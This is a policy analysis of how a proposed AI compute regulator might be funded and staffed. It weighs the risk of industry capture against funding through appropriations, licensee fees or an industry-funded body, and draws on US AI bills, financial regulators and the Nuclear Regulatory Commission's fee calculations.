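# Fee funding, technical staffing and capture risk for AI compute regulators

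## What an AI compute regulator does and what capture means

An AI compute regulator would be a public body that tracks the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. "Compute" is the industry's word for the processing capacity of those chips. The regulator would record who holds large numbers of them and where, check what the holders report about their use, inspect data centres and report discrepancies. No country has yet given a single agency all these tasks. Existing agencies do parts of the work, and bills before the US Congress would add to that work.

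Compute appeals to policymakers because it is easier to find than the rest of AI. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, while advanced chips come from a small number of factories, fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. But the concentration that makes chips easy to count also means that the regulator oversees a handful of very rich firms. Those firms could end up funding the regulator, hiring its staff and supplying most of the information it bases decisions on. This creates a persistent worry about regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

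### The regulator's tasks

The regulator's work starts with a compute registry, which would use a unique identifier on each advanced chip to track it from fabrication through deployment to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, rates such a registry as feasible in the near term. One reason is that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometres, the relevant scale.

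A registry shows where chips are and who owns them, but not what they are doing. For that the regulator needs declarations from the operators and a way to check them. The usual proposal is compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out as a subtraction:

unexplained compute = total capacity over the period − declared use that the regulator has verified

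If the compute not accounted for by declared uses is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator passes the check. Ideally, declared uses would account for all of the compute, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a sufficiently high fraction as enough to rule out large undeclared work on the clusters being checked.

Even if records account for 90% of a large data centre's computation, the remainder could be enough for one hidden training run every month at the level that concerns regulators. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, performs roughly 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. A tenth of that is 10²⁵, the level of training compute above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

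Even an honest operator's declared compute will not exactly match the number of operations its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The regulator has to judge whether this recomputation really explains the gap or is just an excuse. It needs staff who understand how training works, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies.

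Inspection is simpler, at least for large sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with far more restrictive aims than most compute proposals, would send inspectors into suspected facilities to confirm the presence and number of chips. Server racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside, and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. An inspector can count the machines without much help from the owner, but learning what they ran last month is harder because the owner keeps the logs.

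The remaining task is to report discrepancies to someone who can act on them, such as a minister, a prosecutor or a treaty partner. Who reports first matters a great deal. Under the Chip Security Act, a US bill on verifying the location of chips, companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, cites this to reassure people worried about government surveillance, but it also means the company would make the initial decision about what counts as credible.

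### Who would come under it, and who does the work now

The firms fall into three groups: companies that design chips, companies that own them in bulk and rent them out, and companies that develop AI models. The groups overlap, and Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres and trains leading models.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In another summary, Epoch AI puts the share closer to two-thirds and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large owners for their compute. According to Epoch AI's notes on method, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue.

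The use of AI compute is distributed differently from its ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A regulator that registers owners would therefore deal mainly with cloud companies, but the training runs that concern it may belong to those companies' customers, so it would need customer records as well as chip records.

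All of these figures are outside estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' reports and capital spending. Epoch AI launched its tracker of who uses compute, as opposed to who owns it, only in September 2026, announcing it in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A regulator with a working registry would know more from the start than the public does now.

The closest things the United States has to a compute regulator are two agencies in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. As *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out, neither can require companies to report AI incidents or enforce rules about them. Export licensing reveals little about chips that never leave the country. The European Union has gone further on models, but nobody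 counts the chips there either. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents, and an AI Office supervises the developers.

### The nuclear model

The idea of a chip registry borrows from the control of nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate. Under the standard agreement, each state must maintain its own system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, which a national authority runs. Plant operators measure what they hold and record what arrives and leaves. The national authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors take measurements of their own to test the state's findings. At the end of each period the accountants work out a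 balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock by physical count

The result is seldom exactly zero, because every measurement carries some error. The significance of a gap depends on whether it exceeds measurement error and how it compares with the amount needed for a weapon (the IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium). A domestic compute regulator would fill the role of the national authority in this arrangement, with or without an international inspectorate above it.

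*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA system a vital role model. It lists the measures that back up the accounts: inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. It also credits the system with uncovering Iran's hidden enrichment facilities, but an exiled opposition group made the Natanz site public in 2002 and the inspectors followed. Undeclared sites tend to come to light by means other than the accounts, which test what a state has declared.

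The analogy weakens further when regulators try to track use. Inspectors can measure plutonium long after it is produced, but they cannot tell by examining a chip whether it has run a forbidden job. Compute accounting therefore relies more heavily than nuclear accounting on records that the operator produced.

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on civil nuclear power plants, requires each member state to establish a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each state must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention relies on peer review and carries no penalties.

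The IAEA's safety standard GSR Part 1 is more specific, requiring governments to give the regulator enough money to do its work properly and on time, and enough qualified staff for the number and kind of facilities it oversees. The regulator must be free of pressure from licensees, government departments and political circumstances. It may take outside technical advice but remains responsible for its decisions, and it must take special care to protect its independence when it recruits from the firms it licenses. Neither text specifies whether the money should come from taxes or fees.

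The present American arrangement looks doubtful under Article 8. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and Mehta notes that the government shifted CAISI's remit toward standards and innovation in 2025. A compute regulator in the same department would need firm internal protection from that promotional work to count as separate.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture begins with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industry as a rule acquires regulation and shapes it "primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Stigler had in mind firms that want rules because rules can keep competitors out. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review distinguishes a broad sense of capture, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the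 agencies meant to control them.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They count regulation as captured only if the industry's own intent and action have repeatedly or consistently turned it away from the public interest. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, while strong capture may be a reason to abolish it.

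Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard seems more useful here than Dal Bó's broad one, under which nearly every contact between a company and an official would qualify as capture. The stricter standard excludes lenient rules that happen to be right, lobbying campaigns that fail, and agencies that perform badly for reasons unrelated to industry. But capture in this sense is hard to test for, because someone has to say what the public interest was.

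Companies can influence a compute regulator through money, jobs, information or a shared outlook. Money is the easiest to see. A regulator that depends on fees from five companies may hesitate to suspend one of them. Companies can also donate to politicians who set the regulator's budget, or fund positions inside government.

An inspector who hopes to join a cloud company next year may go easy on it, even if no one has offered them a job. People the regulator hires from such companies have former colleagues there and sometimes still own shares in them.

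Information capture can happen without favours. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that capture need not be corrupt, because officials find it hard not to defer to firms that know much more than the agency does. The recomputation problem is a small example, since if only the operator can say how much recomputation is normal, the operator in effect checks its own declaration.

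The last route is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". Officials lean toward the views of people they identify with, know socially or admire for their status. Nobody has to offer them anything, and they may sincerely believe that the industry is right.

An agency can hardly close all four routes to capture at once, because closing one can widen another. For example, hiring engineers from AI companies makes the regulator less dependent on those companies for information but strengthens its ties to them through career and outlook.

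### What the AI studies found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied which of these routes the AI industry uses in US policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with specialists, most of them American, from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels, could add to it, and said which mattered most.

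| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status of industry figures | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Revolving door, relationship networks, group identity, capture of private regulators, public relations | 3 to 6 each |
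| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The revolving door ranked below the top six channels, but that offers little reassurance. In early 2024 the United States had no AI regulator for anyone to leave, and several interviewees expected the problem to grow once rules existed. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Another predicted movement between government and industry on the scale seen in the defence sector.

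Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US AI policy was already captured. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's central case. The sample was not random, and showing interviewees a list of channels probably shaped their answers. The counts are best read as informed opinion about lobbying over future laws, and are weaker evidence about how well an inspectorate would resist capture.

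*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) develops a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, in five categories, and applies it to 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. Two readers labelled each article. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

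The revolving door appeared in 24% of the hand-picked articles and 5% of the Reuters articles, ten cases in all. Six cases were American, three British and one French. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in office.

The labelling took considerable judgement. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They then settled their differences by consensus and dropped any labels they could not agree on.

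News reports can show that a practice exists, who took part and how officials justified it, but not how common it is, because reporters write about what is new, visible and prominent. They would not cover an inspector's quiet move to a cloud company, for example. Lobbying appeared in only 3% of the Reuters articles, although more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered, worked on AI issues in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

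An instance in this study also does not amount to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the readers recorded mechanisms and did not test whether policy had changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues say that they measure neither the extent of capture nor its effects. These counts are not enough to support their call to treat the situation as an emergency, but the list of mechanisms is useful to anyone designing a regulator.

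### Independence from industry and from politicians

Both studies focus on capture by companies. A regulator can also lose its independence to the government in power, and measures that protect it from either companies or the government can expose it to the other.

An annual grant from the legislature makes the agency financially independent of the firms it oversees, but lets politicians punish it each year by cutting its budget. Fees from the firms reduce its dependence on politicians but make it depend on the firms for money. A minister who can dismiss the head of the agency can remove someone who has grown too close to industry, but also someone who has annoyed an important company.

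Political pressure on AI oversight has shifted quickly. Mehta cites the revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI and an older case, the US rules for designating financial institutions as systemically important. The government tightened those rules in 2023 and in 2026 proposed partly loosening them. Political pressure can also work against AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, media companies, schools and health-care providers, whose interests AI threatens, among the groups that might sway a central regulator.

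The two kinds of dependence sometimes overlap. If companies persuade a legislature to cut the regulator's budget, industry is putting pressure on the regulator through politicians. Wei and colleagues include an agency with too little money to enforce its rules among their examples of a captured outcome.

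## Choosing who pays: taxpayers, licensees or an industry body

A legislature can fund a compute regulator from general taxation, charge the firms the regulator oversees, or leave regulation to a private body that the industry funds. If it charges the firms, it must also decide whether to keep control of how much the agency spends, which makes four possible arrangements. All four could raise enough money to run an inspectorate, so the choice depends on who can withdraw the money, how quickly, and whether anyone outside would notice.

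| Arrangement | Who can cut the money | How fast | How visibly | US example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress, or the White House by holding money back | Each year, or overnight if the budget lapses | An outright cut is public, but a flat budget in a growing industry draws little notice | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Fees, with Congress setting the spending limit | Congress | Each year | Less visibly, because firms may go on paying the full fee | Patent and Trademark Office |
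| Fees the agency may spend without further appropriation | Congress by passing a new law, or the head of the agency by collecting less | Slowly by law, within weeks by the agency head | A new law is public, but a decision to collect less may not be | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its own board, and the government agency that supervises it | Whenever the board sets a budget | Hardly at all, unless the supervising agency publishes its decisions | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) |

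The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveys energy, telecoms, transport and water regulators in its mostly rich member countries, and has found that industry fees fund them more often than government budgets do. The OECD's 2014 guidance, *The Governance of Regulators*, accepts both sources but advises against letting a regulator set its own fees without arm's-length oversight. The surveyed regulators mostly deal with prices and network access, so the surveys are weak evidence about what would suit a safety inspectorate.

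### Money that Congress controls every year

The strongest argument for taxpayer funding is that it makes the regulator financially independent of industry, and it is a good argument when the regulator oversees only a few very rich firms. Elected politicians also set the budget in public and can ask the agency how it spent the money.

Taxpayer funding can be unreliable. Congress failed to agree on a budget in autumn 2025, and much of the federal government stopped work for 43 days. When Congress does keep agencies running on a stopgap budget, it usually holds them to the previous year's level and forbids new activities, which would be especially awkward for an agency in its first year. The White House can also hold back money that Congress has approved. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion of approved foreign aid while the lawsuit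 over it continued.

A flat budget can also amount to a cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, received $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and the same amount for 2025. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue rose from about $47 billion to $115 billion. The Bureau's workload could therefore outgrow its staff without anyone voting to weaken it.

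Congress can instead make the firms pay while still deciding how much the agency spends, which is broadly how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission works. In theory this gives politicians less reason to cut the agency's budget, because if fees fall along with it, the cut saves taxpayers nothing. This depends on fees and spending moving together, which they often did not do at the Patent and Trademark Office. Applicants' fees have covered that office's costs since the early 1990s, yet by 2011 Congress had kept roughly $1 billion of them for other purposes. A 2011 law set up a reserve fund for surplus fees, but the office still needed Congress's permission to spend them, and the automatic budget cuts of 2013 stopped it from spending nearly $150 million more in fees.

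During the 2025 government shutdown, the patent office kept examining applications by drawing on a reserve of fees from earlier years. A fee-funded compute regulator would want a similar reserve, since training runs would continue during a budget dispute.

When a regulator has few payers, companies that dislike their bills can also complain to the legislators who set its budget, and can present a demand for weaker inspection as a demand for lower fees.

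### Fees outside the yearly budget

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees twice a year and spends the money without needing an appropriation from Congress, so it can plan its hiring several years ahead and keep working through a government shutdown. To cut its income, Congress would have to pass a new law, which is much harder than leaving an agency's funding out of a budget.

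Opponents of another financial regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), argued that funding of this kind was unconstitutional. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Under a 2010 law, the CFPB's director requests the amount he or she considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve pays it. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". Trade groups for payday lenders sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the CFPB's funding violated this clause.

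The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only be a law authorising spending from a particular source for stated purposes, and need not be annual. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the arrangement let the Bureau escape Congress's control over its funding.

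The CFPB's money does not come from the firms it regulates, so the case leaves open the separate objection that only Congress may impose what is in effect a tax. The Court has mostly answered that objection in two other decisions. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989) it upheld fees that the Transportation Department charged pipeline operators to cover the cost of a safety programme. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld charges that telephone companies pay to fund service in poor and rural areas. Congress had told the communications regulator to raise a "sufficient" amount, and the Court read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. A compute fee tied to the regulator's costs looks safe under these rulings, but an open-ended power to raise money would be more doubtful.

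The Bureau won in court but still came close to running out of money. Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became its acting director in February 2025 and told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on its funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That November the Justice Department advised that the Bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and that there were none. A federal judge rejected this reading at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

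Funding outside appropriations protects a regulator from Congress's yearly budget fights, but gives it little protection from a president who controls its director. A director who wants the agency to do less can decline to ask for the money. The obvious remedy is a statute that requires the agency to collect a minimum amount and lets someone other than the director sue if the money does not arrive. Congress could still change the law, as it did with the cap, but it would have to do so openly.

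### The funding clauses in the AI bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has the fullest funding clause of the recent American AI texts. It is a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a basis in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI's budget has been about $15 million.

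An authorisation only permits funding, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The draft therefore also lets CAISI's director charge fees to large frontier developers and to the private verification organisations that would audit them. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The director must set the fees by rule, after publishing a proposal and taking comments, and the fees may not exceed the centre's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury fund, available to the director "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation".

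This would probably satisfy the Supreme Court's test in the CFPB case, since the clause names both a source and a purpose. But the cost cap is looser than it sounds, because the fees could recover the cost of all 27 duties the section assigns to CAISI. Some are regulatory, such as licensing the verifiers. Others include partnering with industry on reliability and listing occupations for AI training. The centre would also have a mandate to speed up the adoption of AI. Developers would therefore be funding a body that exists partly to promote their products, which fits poorly with the nuclear convention's requirement to separate regulation from promotion.

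The June draft charges the fee to companies that train models, so a firm that owns enormous data centres but trains no frontier model would pay nothing, even though a chip registry would have to cover that firm. The whole section, including the fund, would also expire three years after enactment. The agency would need a new vote just as it was becoming established, and the firms paying for it would know the date in advance.

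The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), made much less provision for funding. It would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing private verifiers, and would also have to review incident reports. The July text authorised no appropriation for any of this, so the Commerce Department would have had to find money elsewhere in its budget or wait for Congress to provide it.

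The July text did include a narrow fee. Large developers would register each year, giving their names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and would pay fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". Keeping a list of a few companies costs very little, and the clause does not cover the much larger expense of licensing verifiers or reading incident reports. It also does not provide for the Under Secretary to spend the money. US law requires officials to pay what they collect into the Treasury's general fund unless a statute lets their agency keep it. The office could therefore have gained nothing from the fees, unless government lawyers read "offset" as permission to keep them.

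The specific penalty for not paying was $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year, for a company that by the bill's definition had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so rulemaking could only shrink the group of payers.

The June draft gives the director full power to spend the fees but says only that the director "may" collect them, which leaves the loophole that Vought used at the CFPB. The July bill says that the Under Secretary "shall" collect fees but gives no clear power to spend them. A compute regulator would want the July bill's duty to collect, the June draft's power to spend, and a broader base of payers than either text provides.

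By early December three bills were under discussion: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison does not discuss who would pay. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the SAFE AI outline and promised "strong government oversight", does not discuss it either.

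The question of who pays deserves more attention, because the bills would divide the costs very differently. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's present $15 million would pay for 50 of them and leave nothing for computers, managers or lawyers. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on private verification organisations, so more of the testing cost would fall outside the public budget. But the MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and the government would need staff who could judge the quality of a verifier's report.

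Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. In that time, Congress could underfund the agency in the next budget, before the agency has inspected anything. A fee that began on the day of enactment would reduce this risk.

New York has gone further than Congress. Its RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, provides for an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already recovers its operating costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, and the amended act extends this approach to large AI developers. The department's long experience billing powerful companies seems a real advantage over starting from nothing. However, the office oversees developers and their models and does not count chips.

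### A body that the industry funds

Congress could also leave much of the work to a self-regulatory organisation. The usual model is FINRA, a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has to join. Members pay more than $1 billion a year in fees, based on their revenue, trading and staff numbers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes violations, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its board has more public members than industry ones.

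Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in July 2026 for an AI body modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. The model is attractive because a private body can pay salaries closer to what AI companies pay and buy computing power without waiting for a federal budget. The firms whose products create the need for oversight bear the cost, and Congress cannot leave the body short of money by failing to act.

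Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy replied that standards need money from outside the industry. This matters especially for compute, because standards that seem technical, such as the allowance for recomputation, would decide whether firms pass or fail. A body funded mainly by the firms it measures would have to set that allowance against its funders' interests, and few outsiders would understand the argument well enough to object.

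FINRA's size also makes it a poor model. Thousands of brokerages pay its fees, so no single one can do it much harm by threatening to withhold them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own most of the world's AI compute. If those five funded an oversight body, the departure of one could leave a serious budget shortfall. Compulsory membership would reduce this risk, but it would require a statute, and drafting one would lose some of the speed that makes a private body appealing.

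An industry that funds its overseer voluntarily can refuse to pay for scrutiny, as happened in American accounting. Until 2002 the profession paid for its own Public Oversight Board. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to review whether the big audit firms were independent of their clients, and the profession's association told the board that it would not pay for the reviews. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress set up a new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and made its fees compulsory.

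Industry funding moved political control of the new board from Congress to the SEC, which has to approve the board's budget. For 2026 the SEC approved a budget about 9% smaller than the year before.

The law also limits what an industry body can do. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC could review the decision. A private compute body that tried to shut a firm out of the market would likely face the same objection. It could count chips and test models, but a public official would need to keep the power to stop a training run.

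A more direct use of industry money, in which developers pay their own examiners, is already under way. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The July FRONTIER Act had a similar requirement and tried to limit conflicts of interest. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make any part of the auditor's payment depend on the results.

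Those safeguards stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but not from hiring a friendlier auditor next year, which is the familiar complaint about credit rating agencies. Under the bill's stricter rules for licensed verifiers, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, yet its main customers would be the few developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A regulator that assigned the verifiers and paid them from a common fund would keep the private expertise and take the choice of verifier away from the developer.

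### Export licences and a share of chip sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses the sale of advanced chips abroad, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids it from charging a fee to submit, process or consider a licence application. The Bureau's budget depends on Congress.

Since 2025 the government has nevertheless tried to take a share of the sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. In January 2026 a proclamation imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips entering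 the United States, including those passing through on their way from factories in Taiwan to buyers in China.

The route through imports is probably deliberate. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it rose with the value of the cargo and so did not match the exporter's use of the port. A percentage of chip revenue has the same weakness, because it is unrelated to the cost of examining a licence application.

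None of this money is set aside for the Bureau, so its staff gain nothing directly when they approve a sale. The pressure to approve comes from their political superiors. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200 chips to China in a year, a 25% share would bring the government $2.5 billion, about 13 times the Bureau's 2025 budget. An official who recommended refusal on security grounds would be asking those superiors to give up that revenue. An ordinary application fee would create much less pressure, since the applicant could owe the same amount whether the sale was approved or refused.

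The arrangement does give the government one useful incentive, to catch smugglers, because it collects nothing on chips that reach China illegally. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in both houses of Congress in early December 2026 at which members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

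If Congress made the Bureau its compute regulator, the ban on licence fees would not by itself prevent the Bureau from charging to enter chips in a domestic registry, as long as a separate law created the charge. Congress should keep that money separate from the revenue on sales to China, because otherwise the inspectors' budget could come to depend on exports they may need to stop.

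## How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its licensees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants in the United States. It is probably the closest existing model for a compute regulator that recovers its costs from a few large firms. Congress approves the NRC's budget each year, and the NRC must collect most of that money from the companies it oversees. It publishes how it calculates the fees each year, so anyone can trace a reactor owner's bill back to the budget.

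The NRC charges two kinds of fees. Service fees pay for work on one company's case, such as reviewing a licence application or inspecting a plant, and the NRC mostly charges them by the hour. Annual fees pay for the other work that licensees have to fund, including research and rule-writing.

### How Congress came to charge the industry

Since 1952, federal law has encouraged agencies to bill identifiable customers for services. Annual fees came later, mainly to reduce the federal deficit. The budget act of 1985 required the NRC to recover 33% of its budget, starting in fiscal year 1987. Congress raised the share to at least 45% for the next two years, and the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 raised it to about 100%, less some excluded costs.

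Licensees objected that they were paying for work that did not benefit them. In 2000 Congress lowered the share of the NRC's budget that fees had to cover by two percentage points a year, until it reached 90% in 2005. Taxpayers then paid roughly a tenth of the budget, regardless of how much the unfair charges came to. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 addressed the problem more carefully by listing the kinds of work that licensees should not pay for. The NRC must recover about 100% of the rest of its budget from fees.

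The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which aims to speed up the licensing of new reactor designs, added to that list and cut the hourly rate for companies applying to build them. Congress had made all the changes up to this point. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for fixed caps on the NRC's service fees.

### One year's calculation

The fiscal year 2026 figures come from the NRC's final rule, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), published in June.

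| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Budget approved by Congress | 971.5 |
| Less excluded work, which taxpayers cover | −152.6 |
| Less a net adjustment for late and unpaid bills | −0.1 |
| **Amount to recover in fees** | **818.8** |
| Expected from service fees | 188.2 |
| Left for annual fees | 630.6 |

Taxpayers therefore cover about 16% of the budget. Service fees bring in less than a quarter of the amount the NRC must recover, and annual fees make up the difference.

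To set its hourly rate, the NRC divides its staff and overhead costs by the hours its staff spend on regulatory work:

hourly rate = (salaries of staff doing regulatory work + programme support + agency overhead) ÷ hours those staff spend on that work

For 2026 the three costs are $361.3 million, $115.3 million and $312.3 million, a total of $788.9 million. The NRC budgets for about 1,582 full-time staff in direct regulatory work and expects each to spend 1,481 hours a year on it, after leave, training and administration. Dividing $788.9 million by the total of about 2.34 million hours gives an hourly rate of $337. The NRC generally bills contractors' costs separately.

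About $154 of the $337 hourly rate pays the people who do the regulatory work. The rest covers support staff and overhead such as rent, computer systems and human resources. The ADVANCE Act removes these extra costs from the rate for advanced-reactor applicants. The NRC calculates their rate by dividing $282.8 million in reactor-safety salaries by 1.83 million hours, which also gives $154. A review that takes 10,000 staff hours would cost an ordinary applicant $3.37 million and an advanced-reactor applicant $1.54 million. Taxpayers, rather than existing plants, cover the overhead that advanced-reactor applicants no longer pay.

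The standard hourly rate was $318 in 2025. It rose because the hours in the calculation fell by 8.7% while the costs fell by only 3.3%. The NRC had budgeted for about 121 fewer direct staff, mainly because of resignations, many of them under a government-wide offer of paid leave in return for resigning. One company asked why overhead had barely changed when the agency had shrunk, and the NRC replied that it still had to maintain its buildings and computer systems. A compute regulator with a few dozen inspectors could face the same problem from its first year, since it would need lawyers, secure computers and a payroll office however few hours it billed.

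The annual fee for reactors starts with the $682.4 million that the NRC budgets for overseeing them. It subtracts $158.6 million in expected service fees, then adds $3.8 million, mostly for the reactors' share of work on nuclear waste and transport. That leaves $527.6 million, which the NRC divides equally among 95 reactors:

$527.6 million ÷ 95 ≈ $5.554 million per reactor

Each reactor also owes $325,000 toward the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning, for a total of $5.879 million. An older reactor pays as much as one with twice its output. The NRC has a sliding scale for small modular reactors, but none is operating yet.

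Equal shares would make less sense for licensees that differ more, so the NRC scores each type of fuel plant on the safety and security effort it requires and divides the cost in proportion to those scores. A plant making highly enriched uranium fuel pays $5.8 million, while one converting uranium into a gas for enrichment pays $1.2 million. For the roughly 2,200 hospitals, industrial firms and other users of radioactive material, the fee depends on how complex the licence is and how often the NRC inspects. A company that X-rays welds with a radioactive source pays $34,300.

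### Work that licensees do not pay for

Congress named some of the excluded work in statute and left the NRC's commissioners to choose the rest. The largest items for 2026 are:

| Work that taxpayers cover | $ million |
|---|---|
| Overseeing and supporting states that license radioactive materials themselves | 24.9 |
| International work, including import and export licences | 22.3 |
| Overhead on advanced-reactor applications | 19.4 |
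| Preparing rules and methods for advanced reactors | 19.2 |
| General homeland security work | 14.4 |
| Fee exemption for non-profit educational institutions | 13.7 |
| Reduced fees for small businesses and other small licensees | 10.4 |
| General work on closing and cleaning up sites other than power reactors | 10.4 |
| Everything else | about 18 |

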